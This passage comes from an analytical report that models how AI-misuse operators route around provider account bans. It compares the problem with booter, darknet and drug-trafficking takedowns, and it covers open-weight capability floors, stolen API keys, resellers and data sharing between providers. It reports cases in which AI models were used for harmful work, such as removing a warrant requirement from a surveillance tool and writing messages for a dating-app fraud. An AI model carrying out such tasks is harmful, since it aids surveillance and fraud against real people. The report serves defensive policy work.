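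By February 2023 the Hopscotch count had passed its old level. Even if the seizures caused the whole drop, 20,000 fewer attacks a week for six weeks is 120,000, less than three weeks' worth at the old rate. By then the displacement ratio for the whole market was close to 100%, unless demand had grown for other reasons.

Most visitors to the seized booters never followed them to their new domains, so those booters can't account for this recovery. Reopening was quick and cheap but restored little of the flow, and the rest came back by other routes. Vu and colleagues suggest that customers went to newly opened booters or changed their method of attack, but they could not trace individual customers' purchases from one site to another.

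Where customers went also changed from one takedown to the next. In 2018, large surviving booters absorbed the customers of the closed ones. After the first wave of the later campaign, the large booters grew no faster than before, and small new booters replaced the closed ones. After the second wave, one large booter gained some of the lost trade. A model that correctly predicted the destination in 2018 would therefore have been wrong about the same market four years later.

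These takedowns provide evidence of exits, which the AI cases lack. Of the 23 booters that never came back after the first wave, two openly gave up, offering to sell their domains and source code or asking for freelance work. The others quietly stopped. Some may have reopened under unrelated names, in which case each would look like one exit and one new entrant.

At least one client did not react to a takedown. Booters sell attack capacity to one another through automated connections, and one seized booter kept receiving requests for three-hour attacks, all made with a single access key, for months. Vu and colleagues think the key probably belonged to a reseller. The simplest interdiction models assume unreactive evaders like this one. The case also suggests that a provider could overcount persistent operators if it counted every blocked request as an attempt to return.

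Other measures targeted booters' revenue and demand for their services. PayPal closed booters' accounts in 2017, which cut their revenue significantly but also pushed them towards cryptocurrency. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that warned people searching for DDoS services that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere continued to rise. The adverts cost a few thousand pounds, and their effect disappeared soon after they ended. MFNIP-R cannot represent this effect because the adverts reduced the number of people looking for a route without closing any routes.

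### Darknet markets

Darknet markets are websites, hidden by anonymity software, where vendors sell drugs, stolen cards and other illegal goods, usually for Bitcoin. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) analyzes 24 market closures using 133 million transactions. Police raids caused nine of them. Twelve were exit scams, in which administrators disappear with users' money, and administrators closed the other three voluntarily.

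After a market closed, total trade across all markets recovered within nine days on average, with a median of three. Five days after a closure, the number of regular users trading on another market was 85% of the number who would normally have returned to the closed one. ElBahrawy and colleagues counted users as migrants to a market only if they had not traded there before the closure. This separates migration from prior use, which is rarely possible with the published AI cases.

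Users who moved had traded much more than those who didn't, with a median total of $3,883 compared with $387. About 38% of users in the data made only one transaction. Casual users therefore often disappeared after a closure, but the trade continued because heavy users moved.

On average, 66% of migrants from a closed market chose the same new market in the first week. In 41% of closures, this was the largest remaining non-Russian market. Most users avoided the Russian markets, probably because of language and geography. User overlap was a more reliable guide than size, because the main destination was always among the three markets that shared the most users with the closed one.

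People do favour large and familiar services, as the market-share prediction assumes, but they concentrate in fewer places than it predicts. The main destination typically held less than 14% of all trade at the time of the closure, so a proportional split would usually have sent it far fewer than 66% of migrants. Buyers and sellers need each other, which gives both a reason to settle on the same place. MFNIP-R does not model this, because a route's capacity does not depend on who else uses it.

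Police exploited this herding in Operation Bayonet in 2017. The Dutch police secretly took over a market called Hansa and kept it running while the FBI closed AlphaBay, then the largest market. A Dutch investigator told KrebsOnSecurity (2017) that the FBI wanted the closure to look like an exit scam. Large numbers of AlphaBay users moved to Hansa, where the police were watching, and the police shut it down on 20 July.

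van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream*, looked at 220 vendors who registered on Dream Market, the next refuge, during the operation or shortly after it. The closure of AlphaBay had led vendors simply to move on. After Hansa, few did so. Some changed their username or encryption key, and many started again with no history, which meant losing the reputation that brought them customers. The Next Web (2017) reported that 54% of the vendors who moved from either market had kept both their name and key, but that new vendors without a history became much more common once the sting was public.

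Trade still moved elsewhere. Van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues report in *Examining the Effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market* that Dream Market nearly doubled its user base to almost 16,000 in eight months, and they attribute the sharp rise in July to the operation. So Bayonet seems to have damaged individual vendors more than it reduced trade. It also made displacement harder to measure, because a frightened vendor who starts over from nothing looks like a new one.

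### Testing a network model against drug seizures

Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, used a network model to forecast where drug traffic would go after crackdowns. The booter and darknet studies measured what happened after takedowns but made no such forecast. Mayors from Mexico's PAN party tended to bring crackdowns on the drug trade, so Dell used elections that PAN candidates had narrowly won or lost, where the result was close to chance. The model assumed that traffickers take the shortest road to the US border or a major port. When a PAN mayor took office after a close win, Dell closed that municipality in the model and rerouted the traffic around it.

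Dell then checked the new routes against police records from 1,869 municipalities. When a municipality gained a predicted route, the chance that police seized Mexican-produced drugs there in a given month rose from 5.4% to 7%, and the value of the seizures rose by about 18%. Seizures of cocaine, which enters Mexico at different places and generally follows other routes, did not increase. This suggests that the rise wasn't just due to police searching harder. Dell also assigned crackdowns to random municipalities 1,000 times, and the real estimate was more than three standard deviations above the average of the random estimates.

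Dell's test also meets the requirement that the analyst fix the model before looking at the result. The shortest-road version used no data on changes in seizures. Another version added a penalty for crowded border crossings, which Dell estimated from seizures before the new mayors took office. It predicted later changes about equally well. A simpler rule, that traffic moves to neighbouring municipalities, failed to predict seizures, so the network model had predictive power that this rule lacked. However, the link between the model's predictions and the value of seizures was no longer statistically significant when Dell included elections up to 2010.

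The test does not measure the volume of drugs diverted. Dell explains that estimating the share diverted would require untenable assumptions about how much traffickers grow and how much the police catch. The traffickers in the model also choose among existing roads, so they reroute without building new ones.

Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system*, allowed for more adaptation. Their simulation of Central America contains two trafficking organisations, local transporters and an interdiction force, all of which learn as they go. A transporter estimates the risk on a route as

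E(p) = (I + 2)/(t + 2.5),

where I is the number of seizures seen there and t is the number of months observed. (This is the baseline version, in which old and recent seizures count equally.) The estimated risk on an untried route is 2/2.5, or 80%. After ten months with one seizure it is 3/12.5, or 24%. When an organisation's losses exceed what it will tolerate, it opens new transit points, and when they are lower it drops the riskiest ones. The operator in MFNIP-R, by contrast, knows the whole network from the start.

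The simulation reproduced the southward shift of trafficking through Central America in the 2000s. Its predicted flows had statistically significant correlations with US government estimates in five of the places compared. At most two of those correlations are independent tests, because Magliocca and colleagues had chosen the model's settings to match the records in several places, including at least three of the five. The model did badly in Petén, in northern Guatemala, even though they had used it to set up the model.

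In a second version of the simulation, local transporters acted without central coordination. This version did worse nearly everywhere and predicted no cocaine in some remote areas that traffickers used. The result gives some support to MFNIP-R's assumption that the operator plans across the whole network, at least for large organisations.

Neither study tests MFNIP-R, because Dell's model finds low-cost paths and Magliocca and colleagues' model simulates learning. Kosmas and colleagues tested MFNIP-R only on synthetic networks.

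### How the predictions hold up

MFNIP-R correctly predicts that markets with plenty of substitutes recover most of their flow. It is less accurate about who recovers. With one new route, the model predicted that small operators would regain all of their flow and large ones only part, but in the darknet data it was the small users who tended to leave.

Set-up costs could explain this. If a new route is worth setting up only for operators with more than 10 tasks a day, an operator with 5 will quit even when a replacement is available, while one with 40 will switch. The model's prediction about size would then hold only among operators large enough to make switching worthwhile. Commey's distinction between sophisticated and opportunistic adversaries is consistent with this explanation.

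How quickly misuse recovers seems to depend on how easily people can find another service. Darknet users had news sites and search engines that listed the active markets, and trade recovered within days. Booter customers had less help finding another service, since a major directory of booters shut down soon after the first wave of takedowns. Three-quarters of the internet addresses that visited seized booters went to only one of them, which suggests that many customers didn't know of another. Attacks took weeks to recover even though half the sellers were back within days. Anyone who loses access to one AI model can name several others, so AI misuse should recover at closer to the speed of darknet trade.

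Network models predicted destinations best in Mexico, where roads and distances limited the choices. Online, habit and connections mattered more, and MFNIP-R includes neither. Booters also moved slightly out of the interdictor's reach. Of the booter domains that police seized in the first wave, 88% had US registration, compared with 69% in the second. The second group had only 13 domains, but the direction of the change fits both MFNIP-R and the weakest-safeguards prediction.

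### What carries over to AI services

The booter and darknet markets recovered quickly from takedowns in conditions where entry was cheap and there were many substitutes. Both conditions also apply to AI misuse. A booter subscription costs about as much as a subscription to an AI model, and neither requires much skill.

Reputation matters for AI resellers, as it does for booters, but much less for the resellers' customers. Buyers have to find a reseller, so one that loses its website or sales channel might also lose most of its visitors. A scammer who opens a new account with an AI provider needs no reputation there, and the model works the same on the first day. Bans on operators' own accounts should therefore do less lasting damage than the seizures did to individual booter sites.

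Banned AI users have less reason to gather in one place than darknet traders did, because a fraudster gains little from using the same model as other fraudsters, apart from shared advice. AI misuse also lacks the geographic constraints of drug trafficking. A shipment has to cross particular territory, which made the routes in Dell's study predictable and gave rival traffickers something to fight over. For AI services, the closest equivalents to distance are the cost of setting up access and the quality of the model, and both can change within months.

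Booter takedowns also differ from AI account bans in the risk of arrest. Police arrested seven people around the first wave of booter takedowns, and one operator who planned to leave the market cited police action as the reason. An AI provider can close accounts and refer cases to the police, but police will never contact most banned users. Comparable AI operators will therefore probably quit at a lower rate than the 48% of booters that did not return, though casual users may quit more often because they have less to gain.

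AI providers can follow up faster than the police did. The police waited 142 days between the two waves of booter takedowns, so a booter that returned within a day and had no other interruptions was online for more than 99% of that time. An AI provider can ban a replacement account within hours of finding it.

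## How much misuse capacity lies beyond any provider's bans?

Banning replacement accounts within hours works only on routes that a provider can close. An operator who has lost all its own accounts may still run an open-weight model, use credentials stolen from a legitimate customer, or buy access from a reseller. Providers can cut off stolen credentials and resellers, but the first may hurt an innocent customer, and the second may achieve little if the reseller restores access for all its buyers at once.

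### A floor under the flow

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer also can no longer monitor use or ban users, and that anyone can remove the safeguards trained into the model.

In MFNIP-R, this means that y is 0 for the open-weight node in every removal plan, so the flow can never fall below what that node carries. Suppose an operator has W tasks a day, hardware that can attempt u of them, and a model that completes a share q of its attempts. If the operator tries each task once, the floor in tasks per day is

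q × min(W, u).

In the earlier worked example, 50 tasks a day remained after both providers closed everything they controlled, or 25 when the open-weight model completed half its tasks.

Bans can reduce an operator's misuse capacity to zero if the operator lacks the hardware or skill to run an open-weight model. Renting one from a hosting company doesn't put it beyond bans, because that company can close the account. The largest open-weight models need server hardware, but smaller ones run on a home computer with a good graphics card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, put these smaller models a year or less behind the frontier in August 2025.

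### How high is the floor?

The height depends largely on q, and most of the evidence about q comes from estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a broad capability index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

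The gap is wider for hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2, from Zhipu, matched closed models released four months earlier on a set of 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

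Public tests may also make open-weight models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't access.

Months of lag don't translate directly into lost tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) offers a way to convert them, using data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Mozilla estimates that the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months and that open-weight models trail by 4.4 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

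2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74.

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, which implies about 7 hours for open-weight models at the time. The table shows the results of the same formula for the other lags.

| Estimate | Lag in months | Ratio of horizons | Open-weight horizon if the closed one is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | 3.1 | 1.5 | 8.2 hours |
| Task length (Mozilla) | 4.4 | 1.7 | 6.9 hours |
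| Hacking (Barry) | 6–7 | 2.1–2.4 | 5.0–5.6 hours |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 | 2.7–3.5 | 3.4–4.4 hours |
| Models for home computers (Epoch AI) | Up to 12 | Up to 4.5 | At least 2.6 hours |

These figures are rough because hacking ability may not double at the same rate as the skills METR tests. If closed models are now improving faster than Mozilla's estimate, each month of lag also puts an operator further behind in capability.

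To get from horizons to a floor, we can assume that a model with a horizon of h hours completes a share h/(h + t) of the tasks that would take a person t hours. This curve is only an illustration, but it gives 50% when t equals h, as the definition of a horizon requires. A closed model with a 12-hour horizon and an open-weight model with a 6-hour horizon would compare as follows.

| Length of task | Closed model completes | Open-weight model completes | Open-weight output as a share of closed |
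|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 86% | 93% |
| 6 hours | 67% | 50% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 33% | 20% | 60% |

If the operator previously used only the closed model and has enough hardware for the whole workload, the last column is the floor as a share of the original flow. Scam messages and fake news stories are short tasks, so even a perfect ban by every provider would hardly reduce how many such an operator could produce. It would hinder a long intrusion into a computer network more.

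Comparisons with frontier models probably overstate how much capability an operator loses to a ban, because few of the known operators were using frontier models. In Anthropic's latest case studies, every operator used its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, except in one distillation case that involved a more capable model. By AISI's measure, an operator who lost access to Opus 4.6 in July 2026 could have switched to GLM-5.2 without losing any capability on short hacking tasks.

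Open-weight models, which remain available after a ban, also keep improving. If they trail the best closed models by six months, even perfectly effective bans would delay operators' access to today's best closed-model capabilities by about six months. AISI regards this delay as time for defenders to prepare. The delay may be getting shorter, since AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. Mozilla estimates that the horizon of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months, which would close the gap in about 11 months if open and closed models both kept improving at their current rates.

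That extrapolation is doubtful because closed models sometimes improve in jumps. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in its records. In December, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models solved the hardest simulated network AISI had built. An average lag is a poor guide to how long open-weight developers will take to match such a jump.

### When a weaker model is good enough

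Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its findings on recent attacks in November 2026, in NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. It had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents to automate hacking. As Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports, the NCSC attributed this largely to freely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is the interface through which other software sends requests to a model.)

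These attackers exploited only known weaknesses, and standard precautions would have stopped nearly all of the attacks. Trying known weaknesses against many organisations takes more persistence than ingenuity, so a model several months behind the frontier can do it. In its 2025 guidance, the NCSC forecast that most threat groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. But the NCSC doesn't say how many of the recent attackers used open-weight models, how many bought resold access, or whether any had lost an account first. The rise is therefore evidence of misuse capacity beyond the reach of bans, but not evidence that bans displaced attackers.

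A weaker model can also do difficult work if given a strong hint. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 some security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Each fix shows where a flaw is, and the model produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

An operator's skill can also make up for some of the gap. The national-security publication Lawfare judged that open-weight models couldn't run a fully automated campaign on request but did help experts work faster. It also described a hacker who used Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. GLM-5.2 performs about as well as Opus 4.5 in AISI's simulated network attack, so a similarly skilled hacker could probably now do much the same with GLM-5.2, which nobody can switch off.

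Refusals do little to lower this floor. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks in its test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Closed models may have helped raise the floor, because Zhipu collected their answers to hacking exercises before it released GLM-5.3. A ban that stops one company from copying a model could therefore reduce the capacity available to every other operator. An interdiction model of a single operator's network leaves out this effect.

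### Does a weaker model mean less harm?

Supporters of bans can argue that even if open-weight models leave some misuse capacity out of reach, an operator forced onto a worse model does less damage. AISI's simulated attack supports this argument. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of 32 steps and then stalled, and an attacker who gets only a third of the way through a network may gain nothing. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

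Criminals' choices also suggest that open-weight models are less useful to them than closed ones. If the two were equally useful, fewer criminals would bother to steal access to closed models, yet Anthropic reports that such access has become the sole objective of several criminal groups. Stolen access is also free and hides the user behind somebody else's name, but saving money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. AISI put the price of one long attack run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models.

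Those prices also count against the argument, because a cheaper model allows more attempts. One run with Opus 4.6 costs as much as 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each run had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of the 71 would succeed 97% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that lacks the skill for a step will keep failing at it. Repeated attempts also make an attacker easier to notice, and the NCSC found current automated attacks noisy.

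Switching to an open-weight model could also increase the most harmful part of an operator's work. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the Iranian developer who had spread free accounts over 16 organisations. Suppose an operator sends 90 ordinary requests and 10 openly malicious ones a day. A closed model that completes 80% of the ordinary requests and 10% of the malicious ones would complete 72 ordinary requests and 1 malicious one. A less capable open-weight model that refuses nothing and completes 60% of both would complete fewer requests overall, but 6 of them would be malicious.

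| | Ordinary tasks completed | Openly malicious tasks completed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, before the ban | 72 | 1 | 73 |
| Open-weight model, after the ban | 54 | 6 | 60 |

The total falls by 13, but the operator completes six times as many of the worst tasks. This increase happens only if the operator wasn't already sending refused requests elsewhere. The life-sciences platform was already doing so, and for an operator like that, the ban only removes access to the better model.

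The argument for bans therefore seems sound for long, difficult projects but weak for bulk work. Bans have a further drawback in both cases, because once an operator works entirely on private hardware, no AI provider can warn the operator's victims or pass evidence to the police.

### Stolen credentials

The capability gap doesn't limit operators who regain access to closed models with stolen credentials, usually a paying customer's API key or login session. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal data-extortion group, used one victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month of attacks on European political parties and related organisations, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic says the keys came from its customers' systems, not its own.

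MFNIP-R treats everything that passes through a node as misuse, which is wrong for a stolen key. Let gᵢ be the legitimate requests that customer i makes each day. The interdictor could then choose removals to minimise

misuse flow + λ Σ gᵢyᵢ,

where λ is the harm of blocking one legitimate request, relative to the harm of allowing one misuse task. If a customer makes 1,000 requests a day and a thief adds 20, closing the account permanently is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.02.

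A provider can usually do better by cancelling the key and asking the customer to create a new one. If this interrupts the customer's service for two hours, it blocks about 83 legitimate requests once, whereas leaving the key open allows 20 misuse tasks every day. But the repair lasts only if the customer also fixes the leak. Anthropic found malicious software that kept collecting a victim's new login sessions after the old ones were reset. The provider needs the customer to act as a second interdictor to close this route.

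Identity checks and regional blocks are poor defences against the use of stolen accounts because the real customer has already passed them. Making new accounts harder to open could push operators towards stolen ones. Misuse is also harder to detect because the thief's requests are mixed with the customer's. If a stolen key lasts three weeks and the operator needs a day to find another, the operator can work about 95% of the time.

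Operators also take this route before any ban. The group that failed to access an unreleased Claude model stole keys from an AI vendor during the attempt, and its attacks switched automatically from its own keys to the vendor's.

### Resellers and their customers

Thieves sell many stolen credentials to brokers, who supply resellers, and the resellers replace each credential as its allowance runs out. This tiered network resembles the drug networks in Kosmas and colleagues' tests more than a lone operator's set of accounts does. Where credentials are plentiful, the flow is more likely to be limited by the number of resellers that buyers can find and trust, and cancelling individual credentials will barely reduce it.

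A reseller pools many operators behind one node, so a provider that identifies all the reseller's accounts can cut off all of those operators at once. The reseller then has a strong reason to rebuild. Suppose that 50 operators each run 20 tasks a day, and that setting up a new pool of accounts takes resources equivalent to 30 tasks a day. No operator would do this alone, because it would restore only 20 tasks a day. A reseller who serves all 50 can restore 1,000 tasks a day with the same resources, or the equivalent of 0.6 tasks a day per operator.

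On darknet markets, small users tended to leave after a closure. Small operators may not quit after an AI ban if a reseller restores their access and they notice only a short interruption.

Buying from a reseller is risky, however. The reseller that secretly substituted another model for Claude also stole its customers' Anthropic credentials and sold them to other resellers. An operator defrauded this way loses money, gets a route with less capacity than advertised, and may lose its own accounts. The more common such frauds are, the more valuable a reseller with a good reputation becomes, and the more an interdictor gains by removing it.

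In December 2024 Microsoft sued to shut down a group it later called Storm-2139, which had used stolen customer credentials to reach AI models on Microsoft's cloud service and resold the access. Buyers used it to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. A US court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation, and in February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

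In the interdiction model, a court order adds websites and people that no AI provider controls to Y, the set of possible removals. It may also make rebuilding harder. Microsoft reported that some members of Storm-2139 turned on one another after the seizure, and people who distrust each other will form fewer new links. MFNIP-R keeps the limits on new links fixed, so it would not capture this benefit. We can't tell from the quarrels how many of the group's customers found another seller.

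### Products that outlast a ban

A ban stops an operator from building anything new with a provider's model, but the operator's finished products stay in use. The Malian surveillance system that kept running after Anthropic's ban covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national phone networks. An officer can enter any phone number, and a language model on the intelligence service's own premises writes a dossier on it. The consultant who built the system had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the dossier feature.

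Such a system is a stock, like the Bangladeshi operator's queue of finished videos, and flow models leave stocks out. Suppose someone builds one over 100 days, using a hosted model for 10 tasks a day, and it then answers 500 queries a day on a local model. A ban on day 101 cuts the flow through the provider from 10 tasks a day to 0. By MFNIP-R's measure the ban is a complete success, but the local system still answers 500 queries a day. A ban on day 50 might have left the builder with a half-finished system that couldn't answer any. Against people who build tools, how early a ban comes can matter more than how many accounts it closes.

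How long a product remains useful depends on how much upkeep it needs. If it initially does v units of harm a day and loses a fraction δ of its remaining usefulness each day, the total harm after the ban is v/δ. If v is 500 queries a day, the total is 5,000 queries when δ is 10% and 50,000 when δ is 1%.

Malware can quickly stop being useful. A Russian espionage group had AI agents test its programs against security products and rebuild any that were detected, so if the group lost access to a model, defenders would soon recognise its tools. A database lasts much longer, such as the search engine for personal data built by the activist who used stolen keys. The activist filled it with tens of millions of records and put it on the dark web, where it needs almost no further work. Even a product that needs upkeep may survive the loss of the model that built it, because maintaining software is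 often easier than designing it and an open-weight model may be good enough for the job.

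## What changes when providers share detection data?

Some routes one provider can't close run through another provider's service. The other provider's staff could close them if they knew who was behind the accounts, and they can learn this from shared detection data. The data may include indicators, such as an email address, a web domain or an unusual prompt, or findings about who an operator is and how they work.

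In MFNIP-R, a single interdictor already knows the whole network, so sharing information would be pointless. Real providers each know only their own part of the network, and how much they gain from sharing depends on what they share and how quickly.

### From private tips to shared databases

The simplest arrangement is a private tip from one provider to another. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat operator on its platform, which led Anthropic's investigators to one person using Claude to mass-produce political posts about Kenya in batches of exactly 50. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 election. The person used the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic removed the account and its organisation, and built a detection for this method.

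The tip connected one operator's activity on two services, which neither company could have done alone. It doesn't show that a ban moved the operator to Claude, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the operator started using Claude before or after OpenAI acted. The benefit of the tip was also small, since Anthropic found no sign that the posts had reached real people, and the operator often brought drafts that Claude only had to polish.

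Providers also publish indicators in their threat reports, which is how OpenAI linked the A2Z operation to one that Anthropic had found. A published indicator can help a small provider that nobody would have thought to alert, but the operator can also read it and replace whatever it exposes.

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI companies founded in 2023, runs a more formal scheme. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that its members signed in March 2025. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part. They may share information about flaws in models (such as ways around safeguards), attempts to access or manipulate models without permission, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security,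 which includes detecting misuse and profiling the people behind it.

The agreement doesn't mention fraud or influence operations, so a tip like the Kenyan one would not clearly be covered. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and information about security weaknesses. The Forum reports that sharing has improved members' security, but it doesn't say how many indicators were shared or how many operators were caught.

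Distillation fits the agreement better. On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese-linked industrial espionage, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). The largest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured, by operators affiliated with Alibaba, ran from May to July. The announcement evidently did not deter the operators, but this isn't a fair test of sharing, because the campaign might have been larger without it.

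Social media companies have shared data for longer. Members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) share *hashes*, short codes computed from a file, so that one platform can recognise a video that another has already identified. GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025) reports that the database covers 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts. According to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026), Anthropic and six other companies joined that year, and GIFCT activated its procedure for responding to violent attacks 14 times, up from seven in 2024. These figures don't show how much terrorist material the platforms removed as a result.

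Shared hashes would be of little use against an operator who moves to another AI provider after a ban. Hashes can identify a propaganda video because it is the same file wherever someone uploads it, but a language model writes new text for each request. Providers need to share data about accounts and behaviour instead, which is harder to match and more sensitive.

Lantern, a programme for sharing signals about child sexual exploitation, reports outcomes. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* lists 28 technology companies and three financial institutions as participants. They shared 983,602 signals in 2025, but about 96% of these were web addresses or hashes. Only 6,941, or 0.7%, were details of accounts.

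Participants reported acting against at least 31,504 accounts in 2025 because of Lantern, down from 102,082 in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. Both figures exclude action by the company that first shared the signal. Companies report outcomes voluntarily and keep changing how they track them, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean Lantern has become less effective. But they also shared fewer account details than the year before, which may have contributed to the fall.

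In one Lantern case, the gaming platform Roblox used signals from Meta to find alternate accounts linked to a user it had banned. Data from another company can therefore help a provider detect banned users who return to its own service, as well as those who switch from another. The Tech Coalition plans to involve more companies that offer AI services in 2026.

### A fraud divided among several models

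The China-based studio with more than 20 dating apps shows why one provider's data may not be enough. Claude wrote the messages for over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. The studio mixed these profiles with those of paid workers, about three invented people to each worker, so that a worker could appear on a video call if a user became suspicious. Other models suggested the workers' replies and made the profile pictures.

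None of this work looked like fraud by itself. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic reports that no single exchange revealed the deception or the payments. The provider of the image model would have seen requests for portraits, and the provider of the reply model would have seen short, flirtatious messages. Anthropic probably saw the most of the operation because the studio had also used Claude to build the apps.

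Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, including those of its employees, and gave its findings to the other AI companies so that they could act too. It published the apps' names and web domains, and privately told Apple and Google how the apps had deceived app store reviewers. Anthropic doesn't say what the other AI companies did with the information or whether the studio recovered.

Providers acting together should help most when the models do separate jobs. If Anthropic had acted alone, the studio would have needed one new model for its conversations and could have kept everything else. If the studio lost all three models and had an independent 80% chance of replacing each within a week, it would have a 51% chance of replacing them all in that time. The advantage of acting together would be smaller if one new model could do two of the jobs, as a general chat model probably could here.

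### Another move for the interdictors

MFNIP-R makes three assumptions that sharing can overturn:

- The operator moves last. With sharing, the provider to which the operator has moved can respond with a ban of its own.
- A new link is safe once the operator has added it. A tip can make the new accounts detectable, or let a provider refuse them before they carry any work.
- Removing one node reveals nothing about the others, because the interdictor knows them all already. In practice, a ban can produce evidence that exposes other accounts.

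Anthropic has seen that kind of exposure on its own service. One reseller's customer used its relay to write a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic traced the logins behind the relay to proxy servers shared with a set of fraudulent accounts it had already banned. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Investigating one operator can therefore lead to others who use the same suppliers, and those suppliers may serve customers of several AI companies.

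The value of a tip depends on what else the operator can use. In the earlier example, the operator has 100 tasks a day and has just lost the accounts called A1. Provider B's accounts can complete 30 tasks, a second pool of accounts with Provider A (A2) can complete 40, and an open-weight model (O) can complete 50. Let p be the chance that Provider A connects A2 with A1 and closes it, and let q be the chance that a tip from A leads B to close its accounts. If these chances are independent and the operator can add both A2 and O, the expected flow is

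100 − 20p − 10q − 20pq.

The last term means that a tip does more when Provider A has also closed its own accounts:

| Does A close A2? | Flow if B does nothing | Flow if B closes its accounts | Tasks a day prevented by the tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Yes | 80 | 50 | 30 |

Sharing does not replace a thorough linked ban, because the tip prevents more tasks when A2 is closed. While A2 is open, the operator has more capacity than work, so losing B's capacity of 30 tasks a day reduces the flow by only 10. Once A2 is closed, the operator has no spare capacity, so the same loss reduces the flow by the full 30. If O completes only half its tasks, the tip prevents 20 tasks a day with A2 open and 30 with it closed.

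### Should the first provider wait?

A provider that finds an operator can ban the accounts immediately and then tip off other providers, or wait so that they can all act together. Suppose Provider A can close both A1 and A2, Provider B needs three days to check a tip, and O takes five days to set up.

If A bans at once, the operator completes 30 tasks a day through B for three days, none for two days, and then 50 a day through O, for a total of 1,340 tasks in 30 days. If A waits for B, the operator completes 90 tasks a day for three days, none for the next five, and then 50 a day, for a total of 1,370, so waiting is slightly worse.

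But an immediate ban may warn the operator to replace the accounts at B before B's staff finish checking. If B then fails to find the new accounts, the operator completes another 30 tasks a day for the remaining 27 days, or 810 in all. Waiting is better if the chance of this is more than about 4%. Dutch police made a similar trade-off in Operation Bayonet, when they let the Hansa market keep trading to watch its users.

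The harm done while a provider waits to ban accounts depends on what the operator is doing. Three more days of fake news about electricity prices may be acceptable, but three more days of hospital intrusions would not be. A provider can also send the tip first and ban the accounts as soon as the harm becomes serious.

### What richer models can include

Operations researchers have already relaxed some of the assumptions that no longer hold when providers share data. Kosmas and colleagues add a second interdictor to their multi-period model, such as a social service working alongside the police. It can help victims leave a trafficker and protect people the trafficker might recruit next. Protecting a potential recruit closes a route before anyone has used it, much as a provider might use shared data to refuse a sign-up.

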